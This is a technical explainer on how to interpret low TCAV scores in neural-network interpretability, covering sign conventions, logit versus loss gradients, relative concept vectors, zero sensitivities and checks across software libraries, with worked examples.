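# Reading low TCAV scores: negative influence, no influence and random-concept baselines

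## What a TCAV score counts and why a low one is ambiguous

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures how a user-chosen concept, such as stripes, affects a trained neural network's output for one class, such as zebra. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method so that people could examine an image classifier in everyday terms, whereas many earlier methods gave an importance value to each pixel. The user does not retrain the network, and the concept need not be one of its labels. A set of example pictures is enough to define the concept; one test in the paper used only 30 per concept, taken from a search engine. TCAV produces a score between 0 and 1 for each combination of concept, class and layer.

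A TCAV score of 0.9 for stripes and zebra means that for nine zebra photos in ten, a small push of the network's internal state towards stripes raises the zebra output. Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones because researchers have read them in two incompatible ways. Some take a score of 0.1 to mean that stripes do not matter to the class, while others take it to mean that stripes count against it. An auditor who tests the concept "female" against the class "doctor" and gets 0.05 would report no bias under the first reading and a bias under the second.

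### From pictures to a direction

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. If a layer has m units, its activations for an image x form a point f(x) in m-dimensional space. The remaining layers turn that point into one number per class, called the logit, which the network then converts into a probability. Below, h is the part of the network that computes the zebra logit from the activations, so the zebra logit for image x is h(f(x)).

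To locate stripes in this space, an analyst gathers a concept set (photos of striped things) and a comparison set (usually random photos), runs both through the network and records the activations at the chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's boundary is flat, and the concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector perpendicular to it, its normal, that points to the concept set's side. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), whose *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* studies how much these vectors change from one random comparison set to the next, list several ways to fit a CAV, including support vector machines and logistic regression. In the simplest method, the analyst fits no boundary and instead subtracts the mean activation of the comparison set from that of the concept set.

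Computing a CAV does not involve the zebra logit. The CAV describes where striped things lie relative to other things in one layer. A separate quantity, the sensitivity, addresses whether the network uses that direction when it scores zebras.

### The sensitivity of one image

For a single zebra photo x, the sensitivity S(x) is the rate at which the zebra logit changes as the activations move along the CAV, written v:

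S(x) = limit, as ε goes to 0, of [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h(f(x)) measures how fast the logit changes with the activation of each unit in the layer. Its dot product with the concept direction v is the sum of these rates, each weighted by the corresponding component of v.

Suppose a layer has two units and the stripes CAV is v = (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. If the gradient at one zebra photo is (2, −1), then S = 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0, and a step of 0.01 towards stripes raises the logit by about 0.01. If the gradient at another photo is (−1, 0.5), then S = −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5, and the same step lowers the logit by about 0.005. Li explains in *Detecting Concepts*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, that the sensitivity is positive when the angle between the gradient and the CAV is less than 90 degrees and negative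 when it is more. At exactly 90 degrees, the sensitivity is zero.

The derivative describes the effect of a small step from the photo's current activations. Zebra photos already contain stripes, so a negative value means that slightly more of the stripes direction would lower the output for that photo. The derivative does not show how removing the stripes would change the output.

### Ten zebra photos

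The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a sensitivity above zero:

TCAV score = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images)

Suppose an analyst tests the stripes concept on three different networks with the same ten zebra photos, and obtains these (invented) sensitivities.

| Photo | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | +0.6 | −0.7 |
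| 2 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −1.3 |
| 3 | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| 4 | +1.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 5 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| 6 | +0.7 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 7 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| 8 | +1.1 | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| 9 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| 10 | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Above zero | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| **TCAV score** | **0.9** | **0.5** | **0.1** |
| Mean sensitivity | +0.73 | +0.01 | −0.64 |

In network A, stripes raise the zebra output for almost every image. In network B, they raise it for some images and lower it for others, and the effects nearly cancel. In network C, stripes lower the zebra output about as strongly and consistently as they raise it in A. It would therefore be a mistake to read C's score of 0.1 as "stripes hardly matter here", since B is the network with no consistent response.

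The score is the fraction of values strictly above zero. Network C would still score 0.1 if every number in the last column were divided by a thousand, or if its nine negative values were exactly zero.

### Two published readings

Reading a low score as irrelevance goes back to the paper that introduced TCAV, where Kim and colleagues treated the score as a measure of importance in an example about diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The network in the example grades the disease from photographs of the retina, on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the proliferative stage). Doctors base the grade on visible signs such as microaneurysms (small bulges in the blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, scores were high for the signs that doctors associate with that grade and low for another sign, which the text calls non-diagnostic and the figure's caption calls irrelevant. For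 grade 1, a sign of a more severe grade scored fairly high, and the network often graded grade 1 eyes as 2. The consulting doctor said she would want the network to give that sign less weight.

According to Wenkmann and Garreau, a score close to 1 means that the concept shifts the classification towards the class, a score near 0.5 implies no consistent effect, and a low score indicates "a strong negative effect". Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), who propose a smoothed version of the score in *α-TCAV*, give the same three-point reading (mostly positive, neutral, mostly negative). They add that negative and zero sensitivities both pull the score to 0, a caveat missing from Wenkmann and Garreau's summary.

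### Which reading follows from the formula

If an irrelevant concept is one whose direction has no systematic relation to what raises the zebra logit, about half of its sensitivities will be positive. If the ten signs were independent coin flips, the probability of one or none being positive would be 11/1,024, or about 1%. A score of 0.1 is therefore evidence against irrelevance in this sense, exactly as strong as a score of 0.9.

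Unlike separate coin flips, the signs of the ten sensitivities tend to agree, because all ten photos share one CAV and photos of one class tend to have similar gradients. If the logit is a single weighted sum of the chosen layer's activations, the gradient is the same for every image, so every image has the same sensitivity and the score can only be 0 or 1, whatever the vector. A meaningless vector can therefore score very low by chance. Reversing a vector flips the sign of every sensitivity, which turns a score of s into 1 − s as long as none of the sensitivities is zero. A random direction is as likely as its reverse, so the scores of many random directions average 0.5. That average is the neutral value, and the score from a single fit can be far from it.

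The formula therefore supports Wenkmann and Garreau on direction, with two reservations. First, their word "strong" can only describe how consistent the signs are, because counting signs does not measure the size of the effect. Second, "few positive" implies "mostly negative" only if few of the sensitivities are zero. In a network where the stripes direction has no effect on the zebra logit, every derivative is zero and the score is 0, so "irrelevant" is the correct description.

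### What the original authors could say

Kim and colleagues define the score as the fraction of a class's inputs that the concept "positively influenced". A low score therefore means that the concept positively influenced few of the inputs, and the definition doesn't specify how it affected the others, if at all. Several details of their paper make the retinopathy reading more reasonable than it seems from the formula alone.

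"Non-diagnostic" is a medical judgement about a sign, and the colours in the figure follow the doctors' view of which signs belong to which grade. The caption may therefore mean only that a sign doctors disregard at grade 4 also got a low score. That would show agreement between the doctors and the network without implying that the sign has no influence on the network.

The choice of comparison set matters more. The TCAV paper mentions the retinopathy signs among the cases that used relative CAVs, for which the analyst trains the classifier to separate one concept from other concepts instead of from random images. A low score can then mean that the concept matters less than the alternatives. Suppose that, starting from an average retina, a move towards laser scars raises the grade-4 logit at a rate of 1, while a move towards an irrelevant sign changes it at a rate of 0. If the CAV is computed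 as a difference of means, the relative CAV for the irrelevant sign, with laser scars as the comparison, points towards that sign and away from the scars. The sensitivity along it is 0 − 1 = −1, and it stays negative when the vector is rescaled to length 1. If the same holds for most images, the irrelevant sign scores close to 0 even though it has no effect of its own.

The TCAV paper also reports a controlled experiment, which trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images and varied how often the caption was wrong. Each network's accuracy on images without captions measured how much it relied on the picture itself. For cucumbers, the score of the picture concept rose with that accuracy, so in that case a lower score did go with less use. But accuracy without captions measures reliance on a scale with no negative values, and the experiment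 included no concept known to count against a class. The experiment therefore supports using the score to rank helpful concepts, but it doesn't show whether concepts at the bottom of the ranking are neutral or harmful.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" reports that every result in the paper passed a two-sided test against a score of 0.5, and it treats passing as a sign that the concept is related to the class prediction. The low-scoring retinopathy sign must have passed too, so by the paper's own criterion it is not irrelevant to the network, which conflicts with the paper's interpretation. The conflict is weaker because the score came from a relative CAV, and the test may have picked up the contrast between the signs. In that case the score describes the contrast, and the analyst still does not know what the sign does alone.

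### How tutorials and textbooks word it

A newcomer may see a low TCAV score read as either negative influence or no influence. On PyPI, Python's package index, the description of the original TCAV software says it can show "how much race or gender was important" for a classification, wording that doesn't allow for negative influence. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) use the language of both negative impact and importance within a page of their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. For a single image, they call any derivative that is not positive a negative impact, so zero counts as negative. For the whole class, they say the score shows whether the concept's presence is important. Li's chapter explains a score of 0.8 but not low scores.

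Captum's *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for a library of explanation tools, shows the mistake in working code. It trains one classifier to separate striped pictures from a set of random pictures and reports a score for each side on 50 zebra photos. In one layer, stripes score 1 with a magnitude of 1.7528, and the random set scores 0 with a magnitude of −1.7528. With a second random set, the scores in the same layer are 0.98 for stripes and 0.02 for the random set. The equal and opposite magnitudes show that the two scores are one measurement taken in two directions. The first random set scores 0 because moving towards it means moving away from stripes, and the network is exactly as sensitive to that move. The tutorial instead concludes that the zebra photos are very sensitive to stripes "as opposed to any random concept".

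Other guides use the signed reading. *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a tutorial for the interactive model-analysis tool LIT, shows each score as a bar against a reference point obtained from randomly chosen examples, usually near 0.5. A bar to the right means positive influence, and a bar to the left means negative influence. If a concept does not differ significantly from random examples, the tool displays a message, which the tutorial interprets as no specific effect. In its example, a classifier of film reviews, mentions of acting score about 0.91 for the positive class, while mentions of music fail the significance test. The tutorial also notes that in a two-class model, a positive influence on one class is automatically a negative influence on the other, so a low score is hard to read as an absence of influence. Its only overstatement is that a larger bar means a greater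 influence, since the bar measures a share of examples rather than the strength of the influence.

*Explaining Explainability* (2024), a set of recommendations for using CAVs, likewise compares each concept with the mean score of random CAVs, and reads scores above that mean as positive sensitivity and scores below it as negative. The documentation of PyTorch Concepts' *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score*, a function that computes the score, calls a concept relevant when its score is far from 0.5 in either direction. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) defines a related score that uses a finite step along the CAV instead of a derivative, and shifts it by 0.5 so that 0 means irrelevance. With the same shift, network C's score of 0.1 would become −0.4, which few people would read as "unimportant".

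### Possible causes of a low score

The signed reading gives an analyst a starting hypothesis, namely that the concept lowers the class output. The same number can also arise in other ways, which an analyst can check in this order:

1. The CAV points away from the concept set, or the software differentiates a quantity that falls when the class output rises, so that a positive influence appears as a negative one.
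2. Many of the sensitivities are exactly zero, and the score counts them together with the negative ones.
3. The sensitivities are negative but so small that they make no practical difference to the output.
4. Random concepts also score low for this class and layer, so the low value has nothing to do with stripes.
5. The analyst has fitted too few CAVs to tell the low score from chance.
6. The sensitivities lie so close to zero that a new comparison set flips many of their signs, and the low score disappears on a refit.
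7. The CAV does not represent the concept well, or it also encodes something else, such as the grassland behind the animals, which is what actually lowers the output.
8. The concept really does lower the class output, in which case adding it to inputs or removing it from them should change the output accordingly.

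## Checking which way the vector and the gradient point

Each sensitivity is the product of a gradient and a CAV, and the direction of both depends on choices in the software. If only one points the wrong way, every sensitivity changes sign, and network A's score of 0.9 for stripes becomes 0.1. If both do, the errors cancel. An analyst with a low score should check that neither one alone is reversed before considering how the concept influences the network.

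### Which set the CAV points to

A linear classifier with labels 0 and 1 learns a weight vector that points towards the examples with label 1. If the software gave the striped pictures label 0, the weight vector points towards the random pictures, so the stripes CAV is the negative of that vector.

Libraries handle this in different ways. *tcav pytorch*, a third-party port of the original TensorFlow package, numbers the sets in the order the user lists them, so the concept normally gets label 0, and then negates the weights. DetoxAI, which also fits CAVs, gives label 1 to the examples that contain the concept and uses the weights unchanged. Both are correct, but if a script labels its data the first way and uses the weights the second way, its CAV points away from the concept.

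Captum lists its paired scores in the order the user named the sets, so someone who reads the wrong entry for stripes sees 0.02 instead of 0.98. Users can also provide their own classifier, which must return its weight vectors in the same order as its labels. If the orders differ, the scores swap places.

The orientation of a CAV is easy to test with striped and random pictures that were not used to train it. The dot product of a picture's activations with the CAV should be higher, on average, for the striped pictures than for the random ones. Kim and colleagues ranked pictures in a similar way to judge whether their CAVs had captured the intended concept. They sorted pictures of stripes by their cosine similarity to a CAV for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes, which a reversed vector would have put at the bottom.

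The test is worth repeating for every concept, because a labelling error can affect only some of them. Scikit-learn, the Python library that many analysts use to fit CAVs, sorts text labels alphabetically, and when there are two labels, its weights point towards the later one. A script that always uses the weights unchanged would therefore get the right direction for "striped", which comes after "random", but the opposite direction for "dotted", which comes before it.

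### Whether the gradient is of the logit or the loss

The definition of sensitivity uses the gradient of the class logit, which points towards a higher logit. Many programs already have code for the gradient of the training loss. For classifiers, this is usually the cross-entropy loss, which for class k equals −log p, where p is the probability the network gives that class. The loss falls as p rises, so its gradient points towards a lower p. A program that uses this gradient has to count negative dot products instead of positive ones.

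According to the documentation of PyTorch Concepts, the original TensorFlow package differentiates the softmax cross-entropy loss of the target class, whereas the paper differentiates the class output. A PyTorch forum user quoted the package's function in *Gradient of activation arrays*. According to a comment in the function, the gradient points in the direction that "DECREASES probability of class", and the function counts an image when the dot product is below zero. An image with zero sensitivity adds nothing to the score, as in the published formula.

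Code that copies only half of this arrangement reverses the direction of the score. In *tcav pytorch*, the gradient function differentiates the logit, but the scoring function still counts negative products. The published code can't run because it passes three arguments to a gradient function that accepts two. A user who fixed only that call would get a score of 0.1 for network A and 0.9 for network C.

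Other programs correct the sign elsewhere. A script that another forum user quoted in *TCAV/ActivationMaximization gets wrong size* differentiates a loss that falls as the output grows, then multiplies the result by −1, so a positive number again means the output increases. In InterpretDL, a general explanation library, one setting determines whether the gradient code differentiates the loss or one of the network's outputs. A TCAV score built on such code needs a different counting rule for each setting.

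### Why the logit and the probability can disagree

Even with the right counting rule, the TensorFlow package computes a slightly different score from the formula in the paper. The package counts the images for which log p rises, while the formula uses the logit. Log p can fall while the logit rises, because the probability of a class also depends on the logits of the other classes.

Write h_k for the logit of class k and D for the derivative along the CAV. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, so that

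log p_k = h_k − log Σ_j exp(h_j)

D log p_k = D h_k − Σ_j p_j D h_j

The last term is the average of all the logit derivatives, weighted by the class probabilities. Suppose a network has two classes, zebra and horse, and gives each a probability of 0.5 for a photo. A step along the CAV raises the zebra logit at a rate of 0.2 and the horse logit at a rate of 0.9. The weighted average is 0.55, so log p for zebra changes at a rate of 0.2 − 0.55 = −0.35. The probability of zebra therefore falls even though its logit rises. If the same were true of every photo, the score would be 1 by the paper's formula and 0 in the TensorFlow package.

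The reverse case matters more for interpreting a low score. If the derivatives are −0.2 for zebra and −0.9 for horse, the average is −0.55 and log p for zebra rises at a rate of 0.35. The concept would then get a logit-based score of 0 even though it makes the zebra answer more likely.

The same formula can also be written as

D log p_k = (1 − p_k) × (D h_k − average D h_j of the other classes)

where the average weights each rival by its share of the remaining probability. The sign therefore depends on whether the zebra logit rises faster than the logits of its rivals. A concept that raises all logits equally leaves every probability unchanged, although its logit-based score is 1 for every class.

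An analyst who wants to know whether a concept makes the network less likely to choose a class should therefore look at log p. The logit shows only whether the concept raises or lowers the class's own total. Computing both takes little extra work. In PyTorch Concepts, for instance, supplying a function that returns minus the loss for each input reproduces the TensorFlow convention. If the score is low for both the logit and log p, the choice between them can't explain the low score. If it is low only for log p, the concept raises the class's own logit for most images but raises the logits of rival classes more.

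Published discussions of TCAV do not always distinguish the two. Schnoor and colleagues define the sensitivity with the logit, as the original paper does, so their reading of low scores does not automatically apply to scores from the TensorFlow package. *CEBaB* (2022), which compares explanation methods for text classifiers with the measured effects of concepts, acknowledges the mismatch between TCAV's logit gradients and effects measured as differences in probability. It applies the tanh function to the raw sensitivities, which maps them to values between −1 and 1. This makes the scales more similar, but tanh preserves signs, so a class whose logit rises while its probability falls still gets a positive value.

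### Which class the software explains

The class index can also be wrong. Captum takes the photos and the class index as separate inputs and does not check that they match. Its zebra tutorial uses index 340, which is zebra in a network with the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. Some networks have an extra first output for "background", which raises every class index by one. In those networks, index 340 is sorrel, a type of horse, so a low score for stripes would be unsurprising.

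Scores for two-class models are easy to misread because tools differ in which class they explain by default. LIT explains class 1, while PyTorch Concepts explains the first output (index 0). For a film-review classifier with the classes negative (0) and positive (1), LIT's default score measures a concept's influence on the positive class, and the PyTorch Concepts default measures its influence on the negative class.

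Under LIT's rule, a positive influence on one of two classes is a negative influence on the other. This holds for probabilities because they must add up to 1. But two separate logits can rise together, as the zebra and horse logits did above, so a high logit-based score for one class does not imply a low score for the other.

Many two-class models have only one output, h, which the sigmoid function turns into the probability of class 1. A higher h means a higher probability of class 1 and a lower probability of class 0. Captum needs no class index for such a model, and PyTorch Concepts ignores the index if the output has a single dimension. If the user asks PyTorch Concepts for class 0, the score therefore still describes class 1. To explain class 0, the user has to negate the output.

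A softmax loss fails in another way with a single output. Softmax over one number always gives a probability of 1, so the loss is constant, every derivative is zero and every concept scores 0. Adding a second output fixed at 0 solves the problem, because softmax over 0 and h gives class 1 the same probability as the sigmoid of h.

The conventions of the four tools compare as follows.

| Tool | What it differentiates | What raises the score | Which class it explains |
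|---|---|---|---|
| Original TensorFlow package | Cross-entropy loss of the target class | A product below zero | The target that the user names |
| Captum | The model output that the user selects | A product above zero | The index that the user gives; none needed for a single output |
| LIT | Not specified in the tutorial | A positive influence on the class | Class 1 by default |
| PyTorch Concepts | The model output that the user selects | A product above zero | Output 0 by default; index ignored for a one-dimensional output |

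"Model output" in the table means whatever the network returns. Captum and PyTorch Concepts differentiate a probability if the network ends in a softmax, and a logit if it stops at the logits. Captum also lets the user replace the plain gradient. Its zebra tutorial uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between a baseline input and the photo, so the sign it counts can differ from the sign at the photo itself.

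### The label-swap check

Reversing a CAV, which is the same as swapping the labels of the two sets that trained it, turns a score of s into 1 − s only if no sensitivity is zero. The general rule takes the zeros into account. Suppose that of n images, P have a positive sensitivity, N a negative one and Z a sensitivity of exactly zero. The score with the CAV v is T(v) = P/n. Reversing v swaps the positive and negative groups but leaves the zeros alone, so T(−v) = N/n. The three groups add up to n. With z = Z/n as the share of zeros,

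T(v) + T(−v) = 1 − z

As a check, an analyst computes the score twice with the same photos, once with the saved CAV and once with its negative, and counts the zeros separately. Network C should give 0.1 and 0.9. If its nine negative sensitivities had been zeros, the scores would be 0.1 and 0, and it would be wrong to call the influence negative.

A sum of 1 + z means that the software counts zero sensitivities as positive. Any other discrepancy suggests that something changed between the two runs, such as the software training a new CAV instead of reversing the old one. Captum reports the scores in pairs, so this comparison takes no extra work. In the zebra tutorial, the scores for stripes and for the random set add up to 1 in all three layers and with both random sets, so none of the 50 photos had a sensitivity of exactly zero.

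The analyst cannot use this check to determine which of the two vectors is the right one, because the identity also holds if v points away from stripes or if the code has the wrong gradient. Some summaries of the score omit the direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), which compares ways of computing CAVs, reports the distance between the score and 0.5, which is 0.48 for both a score of 0.98 and a score of 0.02.

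### A concept with a known answer

The analyst can check the sign of the whole procedure by running it on a concept that almost certainly favours the class. Kim and colleagues found that the colour red mattered for fire engines and the Siberian husky for dogsleds, as common sense would suggest. The analyst can also try to reproduce the high scores for stripes in Captum's zebra tutorial, which uses the image classifier GoogLeNet. A score near 0 in the same set-up would suggest that the sign is reversed.

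In one case, the correct answer follows from the mathematics. Choose the last layer before the logits, where each logit is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Use zebra photos as the concept set and random photos as the comparison set, and compute the CAV as the difference between their mean activations. The sensitivity of the zebra logit is then proportional to

(mean zebra logit of the zebra photos) − (mean zebra logit of the random photos)

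This number is positive for any network that can recognise zebras at all, and it is the same for every image, so the score must be 1. If the software returns 0, it has reversed a sign or picked the wrong class. If the software differentiates the loss, the score is also 1 as long as the zebra logit differs more between the two sets than any other logit does. The derivative of log p is then the largest logit derivative minus a weighted average of all the logit derivatives, which is positive unless the probability of zebra has reached 1, where it is zero.

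The analyst can test the gradient separately from the CAV with a single photo. The analyst adds a small positive multiple of the CAV to the photo's activations, runs the remaining layers and checks whether the class output goes up or down. If the output goes up but the computed sensitivity for that photo is negative, the software has probably differentiated a loss instead of the class output.

Even if these tests pass, another concept's CAV may point the wrong way, because a labeling error can affect just one CAV. The comparison of average dot products detects such errors.

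### Low scores from relative CAVs

A relative CAV separates one concept from another, so neither side is a neutral baseline. If an analyst trains a classifier on striped and dotted pictures, the vector towards stripes is the reverse of the vector towards dots. By the label-swap identity, a score of 0.1 for stripes against dots is equivalent to 0.9 for dots against stripes, provided that no sensitivity is zero. The low score alone does not show that stripes lower the zebra output.

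For CAVs computed as differences of means, the relative sensitivity is the difference between the two ordinary sensitivities, as in the retinopathy example. This holds when both ordinary CAVs use the same random pictures and neither has been rescaled. Each row below gives the same relative result.

| Stripes against random | Dots against random | Stripes against dots | What stripes do to the output |
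|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | −1 | Raise it |
| 0 | +1 | −1 | Nothing |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | Lower it |

If all images matched any one of these rows, stripes would score 0 against dots. To find out which row applies, the analyst has to test each concept separately against random pictures.

Comparing three or more concepts with one another guarantees some negative sensitivities. Kim and colleagues describe relative CAVs for dotted, striped and meshed textures, where each texture is compared with the other two combined. If the CAVs are differences of means and the sets are the same size, the three CAVs add up to zero before rescaling, and so do the three sensitivities for any photo. At least one sensitivity must then be negative unless all three are zero, even if each texture on its own would raise the output. For example, if the ordinary sensitivities are 3, 1 and 1, the relative ones are 2, −1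 and −1.

Captum's tutorial compares striped, zigzagged and dotted pictures in this way. It finds much higher scores for stripes and concludes that stripes are essential for predicting zebra. Its CAVs come from a trained classifier, so they need not sum to exactly zero, but the scores are still relative and only support a ranking of the three patterns. They don't show that zigzags or dots make the model less likely to predict zebra.

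Relative CAVs are more informative about a single concept when the comparison set differs from the concept set only in that concept. If an analyst's striped pictures all happen to show T-shirts, LIT's tutorial suggests using T-shirts without stripes as the comparison. A low score would then reflect the stripes themselves, because the comparison set contains no other pattern that could explain it. The tutorial's own example compares film reviews containing the word "actor" with copies that use "actress" instead. The result was not significant, but a low score would have meant only that "actress" favoured the positive class more than "actor" did, and both words might still have raised the output. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) points out that the score can depend strongly on a rather arbitrary choice of comparison examples, so an analyst who reports a low score should name the comparison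 set along with the class and the differentiated output.

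## Separating negative, zero and negligible sensitivities

A low TCAV score does not show whether the uncounted images have negative or zero sensitivities, even when the CAV and the gradient both point in the right direction. Schnoor and colleagues warn of this ambiguity, but their appendix describes a value of 0 as "negligible concept influence" in a case where they assume a negative influence in their model. The individual sensitivities distinguish the two cases, and a TCAV program already computes them to calculate the score.

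### How the network produces zeros

In a layer with thousands of units, the terms of the dot product between the gradient and the CAV almost never cancel to exactly zero. An exact zero therefore usually means that the gradient is zero, or that it is zero in every unit where the CAV has a nonzero weight.

One common cause is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. While the input is negative, the unit is inactive: small changes to the input leave the output at 0, so no gradient passes through. Suppose a layer has two units with activations a₁ and a₂, the stripes CAV is (0.8, 0.6), and the zebra logit depends on the layer through a single ReLU:

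zebra logit = 10 − 3 × max(0, 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂ − 5)

The sensitivity is −3 for a photo where 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂ equals 6, because the ReLU is active, and 0 for a photo where the sum equals 4, because the ReLU is inactive. The zero means that the logit is flat close to the second photo, but a step of length 2 towards stripes would raise the sum to 6, activate the ReLU and lower the zebra logit by 3.

In a wide network, inactive units rarely block every path to the logit for a given photo. More often, they remove some terms from the dot product, which makes the sensitivity smaller or changes its sign. This happens most directly when the analyst records the chosen layer before its ReLUs, because each inactive unit then has a gradient of exactly zero.

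Max pooling also blocks gradients. It divides an image's activations into small windows and passes on only the largest value in each, so the other positions don't affect the output as long as they stay smaller. Kim and colleagues flatten image layers into one long vector, so the CAV has a component for every channel at every position. If 2 × 2 max pooling follows directly, three quarters of those components contribute nothing to the dot product for any one photo. The remaining quarter normally keeps the sensitivity from being zero, unless the CAV has weight in only a few places. Lasso, a fitting method that sets many weights to exactly zero, can produce such a vector. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) mentions it as one of the classifiers that can supply a CAV.

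When the logit is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, all images have the same sensitivity to a given CAV, so zero and non-zero sensitivities cannot be mixed. Aslam and colleagues note that this is usually the case for the average-pooling layer near the end of ResNet, Inception and DenseNet image classifiers. The analyst can then compute one dot product to determine whether a score of 0 comes from a negative sensitivity or a zero one. At such a layer, a score of 0.10 averaged over 30 CAVs, the number that Aslam and colleagues train per concept, means that three CAVs gave a positive sensitivity for every image and the other 27 gave it for none.

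### Zeros from probabilities and rounding

ReLUs and max pooling sit inside the network, so they affect logits and probabilities alike. Saturation of the final output affects only probabilities and the losses computed from them. In a network with one output h, the sigmoid function gives the probability p, and the derivatives along the CAV are related by

D p = p(1 − p) × D h

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when h is 0 and about 0.00005 when h is 10. In single precision, the 32-bit format that most networks use, p rounds to exactly 1 once h exceeds about 17, and the computed sensitivity becomes exactly zero. The logit's sensitivity doesn't shrink this way because it lacks this factor. Since TCAV tests images that belong to the class, and a good network assigns many of them a high probability, saturation can affect a large part of the sample.

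According to PyTorch Concepts, the original TensorFlow package differentiates the softmax cross-entropy loss, which has a less obvious problem. Software usually computes the loss gradient for each logit as the predicted probability minus the label (1 for the target class, 0 for the others). If the zebra probability rounds to 1, the zebra term vanishes, but the tiny terms for the other classes remain. Suppose a step towards stripes raises the zebra logit at a rate of 0.9 and the horse logit at a rate of 0.2. The log-probability of zebra should rise at 0.7 times the probability of horse. Without the zebra term, the program computes a fall of 0.2 times that probability and counts the photo as negative. An analyst can avoid this by subtracting the weighted average of the other logits' derivatives from the zebra logit's derivative. The result has the same sign as the exact derivative of the zebra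 log-probability, but computing it doesn't require subtracting the zebra probability from 1.

Numerical underflow, which turns numbers too small for the format into 0, can affect any output. Single precision can represent values down to about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a logit gradient is unlikely to underflow. Half precision, a 16-bit format that saves memory, only goes down to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so small logit gradients can become zero. Rerunning the network in single precision shows whether the format caused the zeros, because they would then become small non-zero numbers.

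If sensitivities are still zero when computed for the logit in single precision, the analyst can take a finite step along the CAV, as in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, to test whether the output is flat only near the photo. In the ReLU example, a step of length 2 would reveal the negative influence, but a step shorter than 1 would not. *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (2024) instead replaces plain gradients with integrated gradients, on the grounds that plain gradients are too local. Integrated gradients can detect an influence that levels off before the photo, but not one that starts beyond it, as in the ReLU example, unless the path from the baseline input happens to activate the unit.

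### Reporting three shares and a comparable size

The analyst should report the shares of images with positive, negative and zero sensitivity instead of one fraction. For a stripes-against-random pair, Captum's first score is the positive share and its second is the negative share. Subtracting both from 1 gives the zero share. Rounding can turn a true zero into a value like 10⁻⁹, so it also helps to report how many values are within a small threshold of zero.

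Analysts need to report the distribution of the signed sensitivities alongside the shares, for example as a histogram. Captum returns only the score and the mean sensitivity of the images it receives, but an analyst can get each image's sensitivity by passing the images one at a time.

These numbers depend on the length of the CAV. Doubling the vector doubles every sensitivity without changing its sign, and the length of a classifier's weight vector depends on details of the fit unrelated to zebras. Kim and colleagues therefore define the sensitivity with a CAV of length 1, and *Concept Gradient* (2022), which extends the method to non-linear concepts, also divides the vector by its length. The sensitivity then measures the change in the logit per unit of distance in the layer. Captum's scoring step, however, uses the classifier's stored weights without rescaling them. In its zebra tutorial,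 the magnitude for stripes is 1.7528 in one layer and 1.9835 in a later one, but this difference doesn't show that the later layer is more sensitive.

Even when CAVs have length 1, a unit of distance can be a large step in one layer and a small one in another. A more meaningful unit is the average distance along the CAV between striped and random pictures. Multiplying the sensitivity by this distance gives a rough estimate of how much the logit would change over a typical difference in stripes, assuming the slope at the photo stays the same for the whole step. If the CAV is computed as a difference of means, the unscaled vector already has this length, so the sensitivity computed with it gives the same estimate without the multiplication.

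The analyst also needs to know how much a sensitivity varies when the comparison set changes. Wenkmann and Garreau derive an approximate formula for this variance when the number N of random examples is large:

variance of S(x) ≈ gᵀΣg / N

Here g is the gradient for image x, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the CAV's components across random sets. A simpler way to estimate the noise is to refit the CAV, say, 30 times, scale each vector to length 1, and take the standard deviation of each image's sensitivity over the refits. A sensitivity smaller than this standard deviation is weak evidence of any influence. Schnoor and colleagues use the same ratio of sensitivity to noise in α-TCAV and warn that the spread of sensitivities across images does not measure uncertainty about the CAV.

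### Three cases that all score 0.10

Suppose an analyst tests stripes on 100 zebra photos in three networks, using logits and CAVs of length 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, all positive sensitivities within a network share one value, and all the rest share another. In each network, striped pictures lie on average 4 units further along the CAV than random pictures.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
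|---|---|---|---|
| Positive images | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Negative images | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Zero images | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| **TCAV score** | **0.10** | **0.10** | **0.10** |
| Sensitivity of the positive images | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.005 |
| Sensitivity of the other images | −0.6 | 0 | −0.006 |
| Standard deviation over refits (non-zero images) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Mean sensitivity | −0.49 | +0.05 | −0.0049 |

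The three-way count separates case B from the other two. No photo in case B has a negative sensitivity, so it would be wrong to report that stripes count against zebra. Ten photos have positive sensitivities, and the analyst next needs to find out why the other 90 are flat. If the software had used probabilities instead of logits, saturation could have produced the same table. Switching to logits might then have raised the score to 1 if the hidden sensitivities were positive, or left it at 0.10 if they were negative.

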